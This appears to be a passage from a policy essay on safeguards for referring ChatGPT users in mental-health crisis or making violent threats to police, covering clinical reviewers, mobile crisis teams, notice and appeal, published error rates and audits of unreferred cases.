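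Clinical reviewers are better than untrained staff at noticing psychosis, mania or a suicidal user who talks about violence. OpenAI says mental health and behavioral experts already help with its difficult cases. But clinicians often disagree about how urgent a case is, and they predict suicide attempts poorly. For threats to others, a specialist in threat assessment may be more useful than a psychiatrist. Both kinds of reviewer and the police would need to see ChatGPT's replies.

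Sending health workers instead of police is meant to reduce the harm done after a flag, whether or not the flag was correct. Since 2020, Denver has sent a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) found that reports of minor crimes such as trespassing fell by 34% in the areas the program served. They did not measure suicide, and the teams don't take calls that involve weapons or a threat of violence. Such a team is a much better choice than armed officers for a suicidal user who is not a danger to anyone else, but the police will usually have to be there if a user has threatened to kill someone. Many places have no such team, so a company that operates worldwide would need to know which places do.

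Notice and appeal help people who have been reported by mistake. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but its policy describes no way to contest a referral to police. Telling a violent person about a referral in advance could endanger the victim or the officers, so notice would normally have to come later. US wiretapping law offers a model. It generally requires authorities to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, unless a judge allows a delay. An appeal can't undo an arrest, but it could require the company to correct its report and tell the police about the mistake. For suicidal users, notice should come before the referral wherever possible, because it gives them a chance to accept help voluntarily.

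Publishing error rates would directly protect fewer people than the other safeguards, but without those rates nobody can tell whether the other safeguards work. A company could ask the police what they found and report how many referrals led to evidence of a plan, a hospital stay or nothing, and how many people were injured. Two hundred cases would give a useful estimate. If half were mistaken, the long-run error rate would probably be between 43% and 57%.

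The company would also have to examine the cases it did not refer, since otherwise it could improve its figures by referring almost nobody. Independent experts could review a random sample of banned accounts with names removed. They would not know what OpenAI had decided or what the users did later, so they would judge each case on the information the original reviewers had.
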